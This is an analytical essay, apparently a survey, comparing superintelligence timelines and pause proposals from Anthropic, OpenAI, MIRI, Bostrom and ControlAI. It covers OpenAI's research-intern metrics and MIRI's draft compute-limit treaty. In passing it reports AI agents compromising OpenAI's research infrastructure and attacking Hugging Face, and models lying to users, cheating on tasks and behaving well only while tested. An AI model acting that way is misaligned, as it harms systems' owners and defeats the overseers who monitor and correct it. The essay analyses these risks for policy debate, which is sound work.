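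Amodei calls that influence the "Race to the Top". His main example is recruiting: he asks people who choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He concedes that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards safer practices. He thinks this is a bad trade because even the best practices in the industry are badly inadequate. Amodei's recruiting stories show that rivals copy some of Anthropic's practices, but not that this makes up for the acceleration.

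Some readers suspect a commercial motive. Alberto mentions the view that the September essay was marketing for Anthropic's upcoming share sale, and the November essay appeared less than two weeks after the shares began trading. Investors might well pay more for a company that says it is about to build a country of geniuses. It is less clear why they would welcome a law that lets the government block its products, though a rule that slows every company can also protect the one in the lead.

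Amodei stated Anthropic's position on stopping in November, when he wrote that a pause was "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are very large, and he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi wants him to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause that included China and everyone else. If he would, his objection is mainly about rivals, and a treaty they could verify would remove it. If he wouldn't, his case for building depends on his confidence that Anthropic can make powerful AI safe, and an early arrival would leave less time to find out whether he is right.

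## When does OpenAI expect superintelligence, and what has it planned around that date?

OpenAI doesn't give a median date for superintelligence in its main documents. In most of its dated statements, it claims only that superintelligence could arrive by a certain year. Its firmest dates are targets for building an AI system that can do AI research, which it intends as a step toward superintelligence.

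### From "conceivable" to "almost certain"

Sam Altman set out OpenAI's general approach in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023). He gave no date and wrote that AGI could come soon or far in the future. In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), he and two other co-founders gave only a lower bound on the timeline, writing that it was "conceivable" that within ten years AI would surpass experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

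In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new safety team in *Introducing Superalignment* and wrote that superintelligence "seems far off now" but could arrive "this decade". This date is earlier than its previous one, but OpenAI stated it with no more confidence.

In a September 2024 essay called *The Intelligence Age*, Altman wrote, "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)" (quoted in Morris (2024), *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*). Counting from that month, 2,000 days end in March 2030, 3,000 in December 2032 and 4,000 in September 2035. Futurism noted that "a few" can mean anything from two to eight, and 8,000 days would last until August 2046. The possible readings therefore range from nearly the same as the claim about "this decade" to a date in the 2040s. Altman added that it might take longer, so this is a lower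 bound too.

A year later, Altman, Pachocki and Zaremba (2025) described the company's internal plans in a livestream, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A*. Pachocki, the chief scientist, thought superintelligence could be less than ten years away. He meant systems smarter than people "on a large number of critical axes", which is an easier standard than being much better at virtually everything. He also announced targets of an AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In November, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) forecast that AI would make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond.

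Altman made his strongest claim in December, in OpenAI's anniversary message *Ten years* (2025): "In ten more years, I believe we are almost certain to build superintelligence." That implies a median date well before December 2035. If "almost certain" means 90%, and the chance is the same in each year until superintelligence arrives, the median is December 2028. If the 90% is instead spread evenly over the ten years, the median is the middle of 2031. Altman gave no such distribution, and an anniversary message isn't a careful forecast, but his median was probably in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

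The latest dated statement, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), appeared in September 2026 and repeats the second target.

| Published | Document | What should arrive | When | Kind of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | *Planning for AGI and beyond* | AGI | Soon or far in the future | None |
| May 2023 | *Governance of superintelligence* | AI above expert level in most fields | Conceivably by 2033 | Lower bound |
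| July 2023 | *Introducing Superalignment* | Superintelligence | Possibly this decade | Lower bound |
| July 2023 | *Introducing Superalignment* | A solution to superintelligence alignment | July 2027 | Target |
| September 2024 | *The Intelligence Age* | Superintelligence | Possibly 2030 to 2035, on the usual readings | Lower bound |
| October 2025 | Livestream | Superintelligence | Possibly before October 2035 | Lower bound |
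| October 2025 | Livestream | Research intern; automated AI researcher | September 2026; March 2028 | Targets |
| November 2025 | *AI progress and recommendations* | More significant discoveries by AI | 2028 and beyond | Forecast |
| December 2025 | *Ten years* | Superintelligence | Almost certainly by December 2035 | Forecast |
| September 2026 | *Research acceleration* | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Target, unchanged |

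### A deadline for safety, then a deadline for capability

In the Superalignment announcement, OpenAI made a loose forecast but set itself a firm deadline of four years to solve the core technical problems of alignment, which means getting AI to do what people intend. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, wanted to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of compute. Other AI systems would help people judge its work and search it for dangerous behavior. The team would also deliberately train some models to misbehave, to check whether its tests caught them.

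OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, spread over the four years. That was a fixed amount, so its share of the total would shrink as the company bought more chips. The team never received it, according to half a dozen sources who spoke to Fortune (2024). OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left, with more than three of the four years left.

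The goal now looks out of reach. Ten months before the deadline, Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (September 2026) that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how AI applies what it learned in training to new situations. He thought they were unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He also reported that OpenAI's main way of checking its models, reading their step-by-step reasoning, was becoming less reliable.

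In 2023, OpenAI forecast superintelligence and set a deadline for making it safe. By the time of the 2025 livestream, its deadlines were for building an AI researcher. Pachocki described five layers of safety work, from a model's values to the security around it, but gave no date for any of them.

Under the 2023 plan, slow progress would have been good news because it gave the safety team more time. But once the company has promised to deliver a capability by a certain month, slow progress is a failure, and managers will move people and chips to prevent it. Pachocki told viewers that OpenAI plans and organizes its work around the two dates. In his 2026 essay, he wrote that the company could make its models better at mathematics but prioritizes automated research because it considers that more urgent.

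A delivery date is easier to check than a claim that superintelligence "could arrive this decade". Altman gave roughly this reason for preferring a delivery date to a date for AGI, a term he considers overloaded. He also admitted that OpenAI had set goals before and "missed them miserably". Reporters sometimes treated the goals as predictions. The Information, for example, described the 2026 and 2028 targets as a "very specific prediction".

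OpenAI argues that its target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 also serves safety, because the system could do alignment research. The Superalignment team had planned to build such a system first and to finish its work on aligning superintelligence by July 2027, eight months before the current target.

### Data centers and requests to governments

In the livestream, Altman said OpenAI had committed to a little over 30 GW of data centers, at a cost of about $1.4 trillion over many years. That is roughly $47 billion per gigawatt. He hoped eventually to build a gigawatt every week for around $20 billion each, but OpenAI hadn't committed to that. He justified the existing commitments by pointing to expected revenue and the company's ability to raise capital, and thought OpenAI would need much more if the research succeeded. If the automated researcher came five years late,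 OpenAI would still owe the money and would have to earn it from other products.

The policy requests are less tied to any year. In 2023 OpenAI suggested an international inspectorate for superintelligence, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and an agreement to limit how much AI could improve each year. In November 2025 it described two possibilities. If AI spreads like earlier technologies, ordinary policy should be enough. If superintelligence arrives faster than society can adapt, ordinary regulation probably won't help much, and companies should work closely with the executive branch and with safety agencies in several countries. In both cases it wanted minimal extra rules for models at roughly the current level, and no patchwork of 50 state laws.

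OpenAI didn't choose between the two cases, although little more than a week earlier it had announced a 2028 target for building an AI that does AI research on its own. Such an AI fits the fast case much better. A government that took the target seriously would have had about 28 months to set up the arrangements that the fast case requires.

By September 2026 OpenAI's requests were stronger. It wanted the law to make companies report publicly on their progress towards recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI speeds up the development of its successors. Pachocki wanted companies to have to meet safety standards before developing more capable models, with outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing those standards. OpenAI's target date hadn't moved in those ten months. As with Anthropic, the company's requests seem to have changed more because of what the models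 did than because of its timeline.

### The research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had its intern, which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In 2025 Pachocki had described the interns more by their usefulness, saying they would "meaningfully accelerate" the company's researchers while using a lot of compute.

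OpenAI measured how much its researchers used coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code with some independence. It also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks with a checkable outcome. It published more results in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. The October figure for agent-workdays in the table below comes from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. An agent-workday is eight hours of continuous work by one agent.

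| Measure | March 2026 | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per human workday | – | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Median researcher's daily use, at list prices | – | Over $600 | $2,400 |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile | – | Over $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Success on tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% | – | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% | – | 35% |

Usage is the weakest of this evidence because, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The success rates are more informative but vary widely by task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work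 that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that the company "set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements, and published the grade". OpenAI's claim is still plausible by its own definition, because "under human direction" allows plenty of help. In roughly the first half of the year, more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. But the definition mentions tasks of a few days, and the longest tasks in the headline results would take a person at most one working day. Outsiders can't check the longer tasks.

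OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If a team's output were proportional to its size, the first answer would mean that agents make the remaining staff about 1.7 times as productive. The real gain is probably smaller, since a team can lose its least needed members first. According to the iXBT article, staff said most of the core ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra models came from people. One researcher still thought he was better than the agents at picking ideas, but wasn't at all sure how long that would last.

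The effect on finished models looks modest so far. On OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch's own estimate for the industry since late 2024 is 14 points a year. The two figures may not be comparable, but if they are, OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher. By comparison, its agents' working hours nearly doubled between August and October. OpenAI warned in September that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its usage figures, because whatever agents can't do becomes the bottleneck and experiments need chips.

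OpenAI's results have exceeded its forecast about discoveries. *OpenAI publică rezultate în matematică, informatică și fizică*, an article on the Romanian news site Ziare.com, reports that OpenAI published results on 372 important mathematical problems, followed by others in computer science and physics. One of these results suggests that the exponential time hypothesis is false. Computer scientists generally believe this hypothesis, which holds that no algorithm can solve certain problems quickly. If checking confirms the proof, AI will have made a significant discovery in the year for which OpenAI forecast "very small" ones.

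### Did the pauses move the 2028 target?

On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs depended on and restored it with tighter restrictions. The same incident involved the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it restricted work on Astra because early evidence suggested the model might have critical hacking abilities.

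The July measures sharply reduced training, but after the August ones researchers mostly moved chips to other work. In the following week, the number of chips in use for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number in use for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class work had been using about a quarter of the chips, and that the total in use fell by only about 2%.

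OpenAI kept its target of March 2028. A month after the Astra restrictions, it claimed to have built its AI research intern on schedule and reported "strong progress" towards the 2028 target. Even if the July pause had delayed all research by two weeks, that would have been a small part of the 20 months remaining.

OpenAI has changed its description of the target more than the date. In October 2025 Pachocki spoke of a "fully automated AI researcher" and of larger projects that AI would deliver on its own. In September 2026 the target was an automated researcher that "can work under human supervision". TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* takes its title from a note that Altman and Pachocki published in June, and in November OpenAI asked readers not to take its reports as "an intention to pursue full RSI". The later description would let OpenAI declare success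 with a system that needs more help, though the two might refer to the same thing, since people can supervise a fully automated system.

The date still looks ambitious. On 4–8 hour tasks, the odds of success rose from about 0.15 to 1 in March to 0.54 to 1 in October, a factor of 3.6 in seven months. If the odds keep growing at that rate, agents will complete about 92% of such tasks by March 2028. Those agents would be impressive assistants, but larger research projects take weeks or months and depend on choosing the right questions, which OpenAI's staff think agents do badly. The calculation could be too pessimistic, though, since researchers may have given agents harder tasks as the models improved.

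Pachocki published his essay on the same day as the progress report, and Kahn (2026) discusses them together in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. In the essay, Pachocki argued that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. OpenAI says it will slow or stop if going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk, so its March 2028 date is conditional. It hasn't explained what alignment evidence it would need by then. A significant slowdown should push the date back unless the schedule has slack, but OpenAI hasn't announced a later date.

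### Is an early start with a slow takeoff the safest path?

In the February 2023 essay, Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought AGI would be safest if it arrived soon and then improved slowly. A slow takeoff gives researchers time to study real systems and everyone else time to adapt. They thought an early arrival would make a slow takeoff more likely and coordination easier.

The first claim depends on a compute overhang, a stock of chips that companies could suddenly put to work on a new kind of AI. If someone works out how to build AGI while suitable chips are scarce, only a few copies can run, and further progress has to wait for factories to make more chips. If the discovery comes ten years later, when chips are plentiful, millions of copies might start at once. The coordination claim is plausible for a similar reason. That May, OpenAI wrote that the cost of building superintelligence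 was falling every year and the number of developers was rising rapidly, so a later agreement would have to include more of them.

OpenAI's own spending has weakened the argument about chips. A company that wanted AGI to arrive while chips were scarce would be unlikely to commit $1.4 trillion to data centers. Chips already in use could still create an overhang, even if models improve gradually as the stock grows. The Astra restrictions showed how quickly a company can move its chips from one job to another. If a model became good enough to replace researchers, OpenAI could take chips from other work and run many copies of the model within days.

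The record on coordination is mixed. Critics of the 2023 essay thought that releasing ChatGPT had sped up the race and made cooperation harder. OpenAI suggested that year that companies might agree to limit their rate of progress, and more than three years later Pachocki was still hoping for voluntary slowdowns. But Altman supported Amodei's call to pace development, and the leaders of rival companies might not have agreed even on that if they had thought the danger was decades away.

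OpenAI tries to keep the transition gradual through iterative deployment, releasing each model so that people can get used to it before a stronger one arrives. Altman called this one of the company's best decisions in his December 2025 message. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that the company now expects AGI to come through steady improvements and wants to learn about safety from current systems. Iterative deployment works best for problems that appear in products. The July incident began in OpenAI's research systems, where the public couldn't learn from it until the damage was done, and an automated researcher would also work in those systems.

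In 2023, Scott Alexander criticized the timing of OpenAI's commitments. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, he compared them to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. Altman's essay postponed several safeguards in this way. For example, he wrote that outside review before training might be important "at some point". Without a date or a test, the company decides when that point has come. Some promises also expired early, including the one to give the Superalignment team compute and possibly a cap on shareholders' returns. Altman had listed the cap as a safeguard, but a copy of the essay in Longterm Wiki's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* carries a note from October 2025 that its information about OpenAI's structure is outdated.

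The modest rise in the capability index suggests that takeoff, if it has begun, has been slow so far. This is weak evidence about the final stages, which Altman already expected in 2023 to go quickly once AGI could accelerate its own progress. Pachocki now has a "strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. If he is right, the slow part of the takeoff may come before March 2028, and OpenAI will have to do much of its remaining safety research while also trying to meet that date.

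## Why does MIRI want a halt whatever the arrival date?

OpenAI organizes its research around a month in 2028. MIRI wants governments to stop frontier AI development, and it doesn't rest its case on any particular year. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone.
2. Nobody knows when a company will build it, and it could be soon.
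3. People may get no clear warning before it is too late to stop.
4. Therefore governments should halt the work now, or as soon as they can.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that halting ten years too early is much better than halting a day too late. Anyone who accepts the first premise will find this easy to believe. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has only a 1% chance of arriving next year and a 10% chance of killing everyone if it does. Their estimates imply a 0.1% chance of extinction from superintelligence arriving next year, or about 8 million expected deaths.

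MIRI itself estimates the danger at far above 10%. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, its governance team points out that training, rather than engineers, sets the hundreds of billions of numbers that determine an AI's behavior. Nobody can adjust those numbers to give the AI a chosen goal. Companies still can't reliably stop their models from lying to users or cheating on tasks, which the team considers a far easier problem than aligning superintelligence. Readers who expect companies to solve these problems along the way will reject the argument's first premise, whatever arrival date they expect.

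### Easy calls and hard calls

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI set out the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's online supplement, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, distinguishes easy predictions from hard ones. When the physicist Leo Szilard warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could tell that a bomb was possible and would matter enormously, but not that the first one would be ready to test in six years. Yudkowsky and Soares think they can likewise predict what superintelligence would do but not when it will arrive.

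Yudkowsky made the same point in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) with a joke law that says the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every 18 months. If people knew the law was true, they would know they had a growing problem. They still couldn't use it to predict when the world would end, because nobody knows what the minimum is today.

The record of AI forecasting suggests that the date is hard to predict. In 2021, the Metaculus community expected the first general AI in 2049. Its forecast moved to 2037 in 2022 and to 2033 a year later. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI won one in July 2025. These examples all suggest AI arriving earlier than expected, but MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed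 any time soon?* balances them with fusion power, which people have said is twenty years away for the past fifty years, and with self-driving cars, whose rare failures took engineers surprisingly long to fix. Together, the examples support uncertainty about the date more than they support an early date.

MIRI doesn't expect the uncertainty about arrival dates to shrink much as AI improves. Chimpanzees and humans have broadly similar brains, but humans crossed some threshold and built a civilization. AI might cross a threshold too, for instance when it becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself. Yudkowsky guesses that developers need between zero and two more innovations as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and nobody can predict when any such innovation will come.

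MIRI disagrees with Aschenbrenner, who gets his date by counting orders of magnitude of compute. MIRI accepts that models improve predictably on some measures as companies add compute, but considers attempts to match an amount of compute to human-level intelligence "almost purely speculative". Because MIRI's position doesn't rely on a curve, it avoids the kind of criticism that damaged the models behind *AI 2027*, but it also gives officials nothing to check along the way.

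The third premise, about warning, is the most debatable. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction Risk from AI* (2024) says a superintelligent adversary would hide its abilities until it could win, so "wait and see" is probably not survivable. But weaker AI comes first and has already misbehaved in public. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a warning, but President Trump rejected a slowdown two months later. The premise is more convincing if it means that there may be no warning clear enough to make governments act.

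### The dates MIRI does give

In its September 2024 briefing, MIRI wrote that it was "uncomfortable ruling out the possibility" of superintelligence "in the next year or two", and that it would be "surprised if it was still several decades away". In the web version of its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, MIRI wrote that it wouldn't be surprised if superintelligence arrived in two or five years, but would be if it took more than twenty. In *The Problem*, MIRI would be only "moderately surprised" by a wait of two decades. Barnett and Scher wrote in 2025 that AI smarter than the smartest humans might arrive in the 2020s or 2030s.

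These statements are vague, but they imply a rough timeline. If "surprised" means a 10 to 20% chance that superintelligence takes more than twenty years, and the chance of arrival is the same every year, then the median is six to nine years from September 2024, between 2030 and 2033. The chance of arrival within the first two years is 15 to 21%. Those two years have now passed without superintelligence, as someone with these beliefs should have expected. MIRI hasn't published such a distribution, but on this reading its timeline is about as short as those of the forecasters it declines to imitate.

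MIRI's argument for a halt works whatever the arrival date, as long as nobody knows that date in advance. It wouldn't work if people learned that superintelligence couldn't arrive before 2060, because governments would then have good reason to prepare for a halt but little reason to stop frontier training this year.

### What the draft agreement would stop

MIRI's governance team published its draft agreement in November 2025. The United States and China would lead it, and each would have a veto over changes. The main limits are on computation:

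| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

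The ceiling on training computation is well below what companies already use. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI used 8 to 40 times that much to train GPT-4. The team set the limit low because nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model, and because models trained with the same amount of computation keep getting better.

The limit on cluster size is meant to make cheating slow. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and perform roughly 1.6×10¹⁶ operations a second at full speed. An unmonitored cluster of that size would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, or four years at a more realistic half speed.

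Limits on computation aren't enough if researchers keep finding ways to train capable models with less of it. The team therefore wants to restrict research into general-purpose training methods, more efficient AI chips, and training spread across many sites, while allowing work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis. It worries most about a sudden jump in efficiency. The transformer cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress, and another innovation of that size could undermine the agreement before inspectors noticed. The team thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted work, few enough for governments to check on them through interviews and whistleblowers.

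The agreement has no end date. The head of its technical body could change thresholds overnight in an emergency, though the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China approved it. Members would review the whole agreement every three years, which the team admits may not be often enough for AI. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the others could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, airstrikes.

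All this is meant to make the halt worldwide, because a narrower one wouldn't last. The team estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### Why prepare for decades?

MIRI's governance team argues that nobody knows how hard it is to make superintelligence safe, so governments should be ready for the possibility that it will take decades. A five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially, or it might end with the main problems unsolved. Leaders can end an open-ended halt if they later decide that five years was enough, but if a five-year agreement proved too short, they would have to negotiate a new one just as companies prepared to restart.

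The obvious way to shorten the halt is to have AI do the safety research. OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to do this, and *AI 2040: Plan A* depends on it. MIRI's team worries that the first AI able to do such research might not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and that a more capable one would be more dangerous to use. The team also doubts that people would know either that the AI was honest or that they could get useful work out of a dishonest one. It concedes that a very cautious version of this approach might work, but calls relying on it an irresponsible gamble. There isn't much evidence yet for or against that judgment of the odds.

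### Where the date comes back in

The team believes its agreement "would be technically sufficient" to prevent superintelligence "if implemented today", but that advances in AI could weaken it. The halt has to start before anyone trains a model that can do most AI research by itself. After that, limiting training wouldn't be enough, because people could use the existing model to find better algorithms. Inspectors would also have to control how people run models, which would be far more intrusive. With delay, there would also be more chips to find, and governments might build secret data centers.

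So the date doesn't settle whether MIRI wants a halt, but it does affect whether this one would work. It matters even more to how governments would get there. In May 2026, MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement laid out a route in stages, since nobody expects Washington and Beijing to sign the full draft from a standing start:

- First, the two governments promise not to use AI for things like cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Each starts tracking its own chips and paying for research on verification.
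- Next, they set up secure channels between officials, tell each other about their most powerful systems, and give notice of major training runs.
- They then negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them. Eventually they turn the result into a binding agreement and recruit other countries.

MIRI doesn't say how long each stage would take. If the first two took six months each and the third took two years, and the governments started at the beginning of 2027, they would finish at the beginning of 2030. The two-year figure is based partly on Scott Alexander's estimate that getting verification equipment ready would take one to two years. Three years would be very quick for arms control. The START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union took nine years of on-and-off negotiation, and at that pace the governments would finish in 2036.

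On the rough reading of MIRI's timeline given above, there is a 71 to 79% chance that superintelligence is more than three years away, and a 35 to 48% chance that it is more than nine years away. These figures overstate the plan's chances, because the plan has to be in place before AI can automate AI research, which would happen earlier. The governance team cites forecasters whose median dates for that milestone run from 2028 to 2033. A three-year route would finish after the earliest of those dates, and a nine-year route like START's would finish after all of them.

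MIRI argues that political will can appear suddenly, after a crisis or a near miss, or when enough voters demand action. That is true, although the Hugging Face attack shows that a near miss doesn't always produce it. MIRI therefore asks governments to build the Off Switch first, so that they could stop AI development if they later decided to. This is sensible, and officials who doubt the first premise could support it too. But the argument calls for more, because if superintelligence might arrive next year, an Off Switch that nobody uses next year doesn't help.

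### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, disputes the assumption about how much harm a halt would do. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, arguing that everyone alive today will die anyway if nobody builds it.

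In his simplest model, he considers only how long people now alive can expect to live. Without superintelligence, he assumes they would live another 40 years on average. With it, he assumes that everyone's risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, launching raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

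The more useful model allows for waiting. Each year of delay makes superintelligence safer, but some people die who would otherwise have lived to benefit from it. The best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where *p* is the chance of catastrophe if the launch happens today, m₀ is the present yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

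If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year (*r* ≈ 0.105), the best delay is 9.4 years, by which time the risk has dropped to 19%. Bostrom finds that the best delay is under ten years for most inputs. A long wait is unnecessary when safety progress is very fast, and it often achieves too little to be worthwhile when progress is very slow.

Under pessimistic assumptions like MIRI's, with a 95% risk that falls by only 1% a year, the formula gives a delay of about 31 years, as long as any that MIRI's team has asked for. But under the formula, it is then best to launch despite a 69% risk of killing everyone, because further waiting would lose more expected years of life than it saves. No one at MIRI would accept that, so the disagreement is about values as well as about how dangerous superintelligence is.

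Bostrom states that he counts only people who are already alive. He leaves future generations to later work and denies that his models imply any particular policy. Someone who cares about all the people who might ever live will accept a much longer delay for a small reduction in the risk of extinction. Bostrom's simple model also has odd results for people alive now. In a footnote, he allows the risk to mean the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. It would then be worth killing 96% of people so that the other 4% could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone believes.

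Another critic, a reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objected to the surgery comparison because a social planner decides on the operation without asking whether the patient wants it. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

Bostrom challenges MIRI most directly on when to pause. In a later version of his model, safety research goes slowly until AGI exists, because researchers can't study AGI itself before then. Progress is then rapid for some weeks or months, fairly fast for about another year, and slower and slower after that. The best plan in the model is often to reach AGI quickly and then wait between a few months and a few years before deploying it widely. In many of his scenarios, it is worth speeding up AGI development. He also warns that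 if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.

MIRI replies that the late pause comes at the most dangerous moment. Under Bostrom's plan, researchers would study a finished AGI and run tests that dangerous systems usually fail. Passing shows very little if the system can recognize a test and behave well until it is over. Researchers would also have to know when to stop, and by MIRI's second and third premises they might not. Bostrom has the stronger argument about when safety research goes fastest, since it is hard to study a system that doesn't exist. But that advantage matters only if the system stays under control while people study it, which MIRI doubts.

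### Is there a way out?

Barnett and Scher list "Not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of their plan. A halt postpones superintelligence, and people would still have to work out how to build it safely or decide never to build it. Bostrom fears that a temporary moratorium could become a permanent ban. Under a strict worldwide agreement, development could not continue anywhere, and officials who meet every few years to decide whether to lift the moratorium could always find a reason to wait.

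The draft agreement suggests lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving the problems they set out to solve, and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build it. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The draft leaves the details open to debate.

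These conditions are reasonable but very hard to apply. None of them sets a numerical threshold, and the United States and China could each veto relaxing the rules. Researchers would also have to build their record mostly on models trained below the draft's ceiling, which is less computation than GPT-4 used, although the technical body could allow larger training runs for safety evaluations. If Amodei is right, models as weak as those of 2023 can't teach them much about alignment. However, better methods would make new models more capable than older ones trained with the same amount of computation, and researchers could still study the stronger models that companies had already trained.

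Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested a different approach, which Bostrom describes as a team of genetically engineered supergeniuses who would guide the world through the transition. A child born in 2030 would be 25 in 2055, so this plan needs a halt of about three decades even if the genetic engineering worked immediately. The paper proposing the agreement acknowledges that it may not last long enough. If a secret project seemed close to success, leaders might have to choose between trusting the inspectors and abandoning the halt to build superintelligence themselves before the safety problem is solved.

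## What dates do A Narrow Path and Keep the Future Human assume?

MIRI's draft agreement has no end date. *A Narrow Path*, which ControlAI published a year earlier, calls for governments to adopt measures strong enough to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* doesn't set a fixed period. He would cap the computation that companies can use to train and run AI until people know how to control anything stronger. Neither plan contains a forecasting model like the ones behind *AI 2027*, and both rely heavily on other people's predictions.

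### Three to fifteen years

ControlAI expects superintelligence within three to 15 years, which from October 2024 means between late 2027 and late 2039. Its founder and director, Andrea Miotti, explained this timeline on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. Miotti took the early end from a recent blog post by Sam Altman. The late end allows for the possibility that adding computing power becomes less effective, in which case better algorithms would still produce gains.

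The lower limit of three years depends on an unusual reading of Altman's "few thousand days", which is usually taken to mean 2030 at the earliest. Altman's post is therefore poor evidence for that limit, although the limit wasn't absurd, since other people, including Aschenbrenner, had given earlier dates.

In the introduction to *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI says that AI companies publicly treat superintelligence as a matter of "when" rather than "if". This turns guarded statements into a firmer one, as Anthropic's news post did, and readers on the forum LessWrong noticed the looseness. One reader checked the two sources and thought they were good enough. They were an essay that the chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive had written in a personal capacity, and an OpenAI announcement that superintelligence "could" arrive within ten years. Another reader disagreed because both were full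 of phrases like "possibility" and "I expect".

Miotti doesn't think the exact year matters much. He thinks governments are so slow that even five to ten years would be a difficult deadline to meet, and he expects trouble even in 15 years if nobody has planned for it. This is close to MIRI's view. But the range of dates still matters to ControlAI's plan, because rules adopted in 2025 would have lasted until 2045, safely past the latest date in the range. Those rules would be of little use if superintelligence were expected in the 2060s.

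### Why 20 years?

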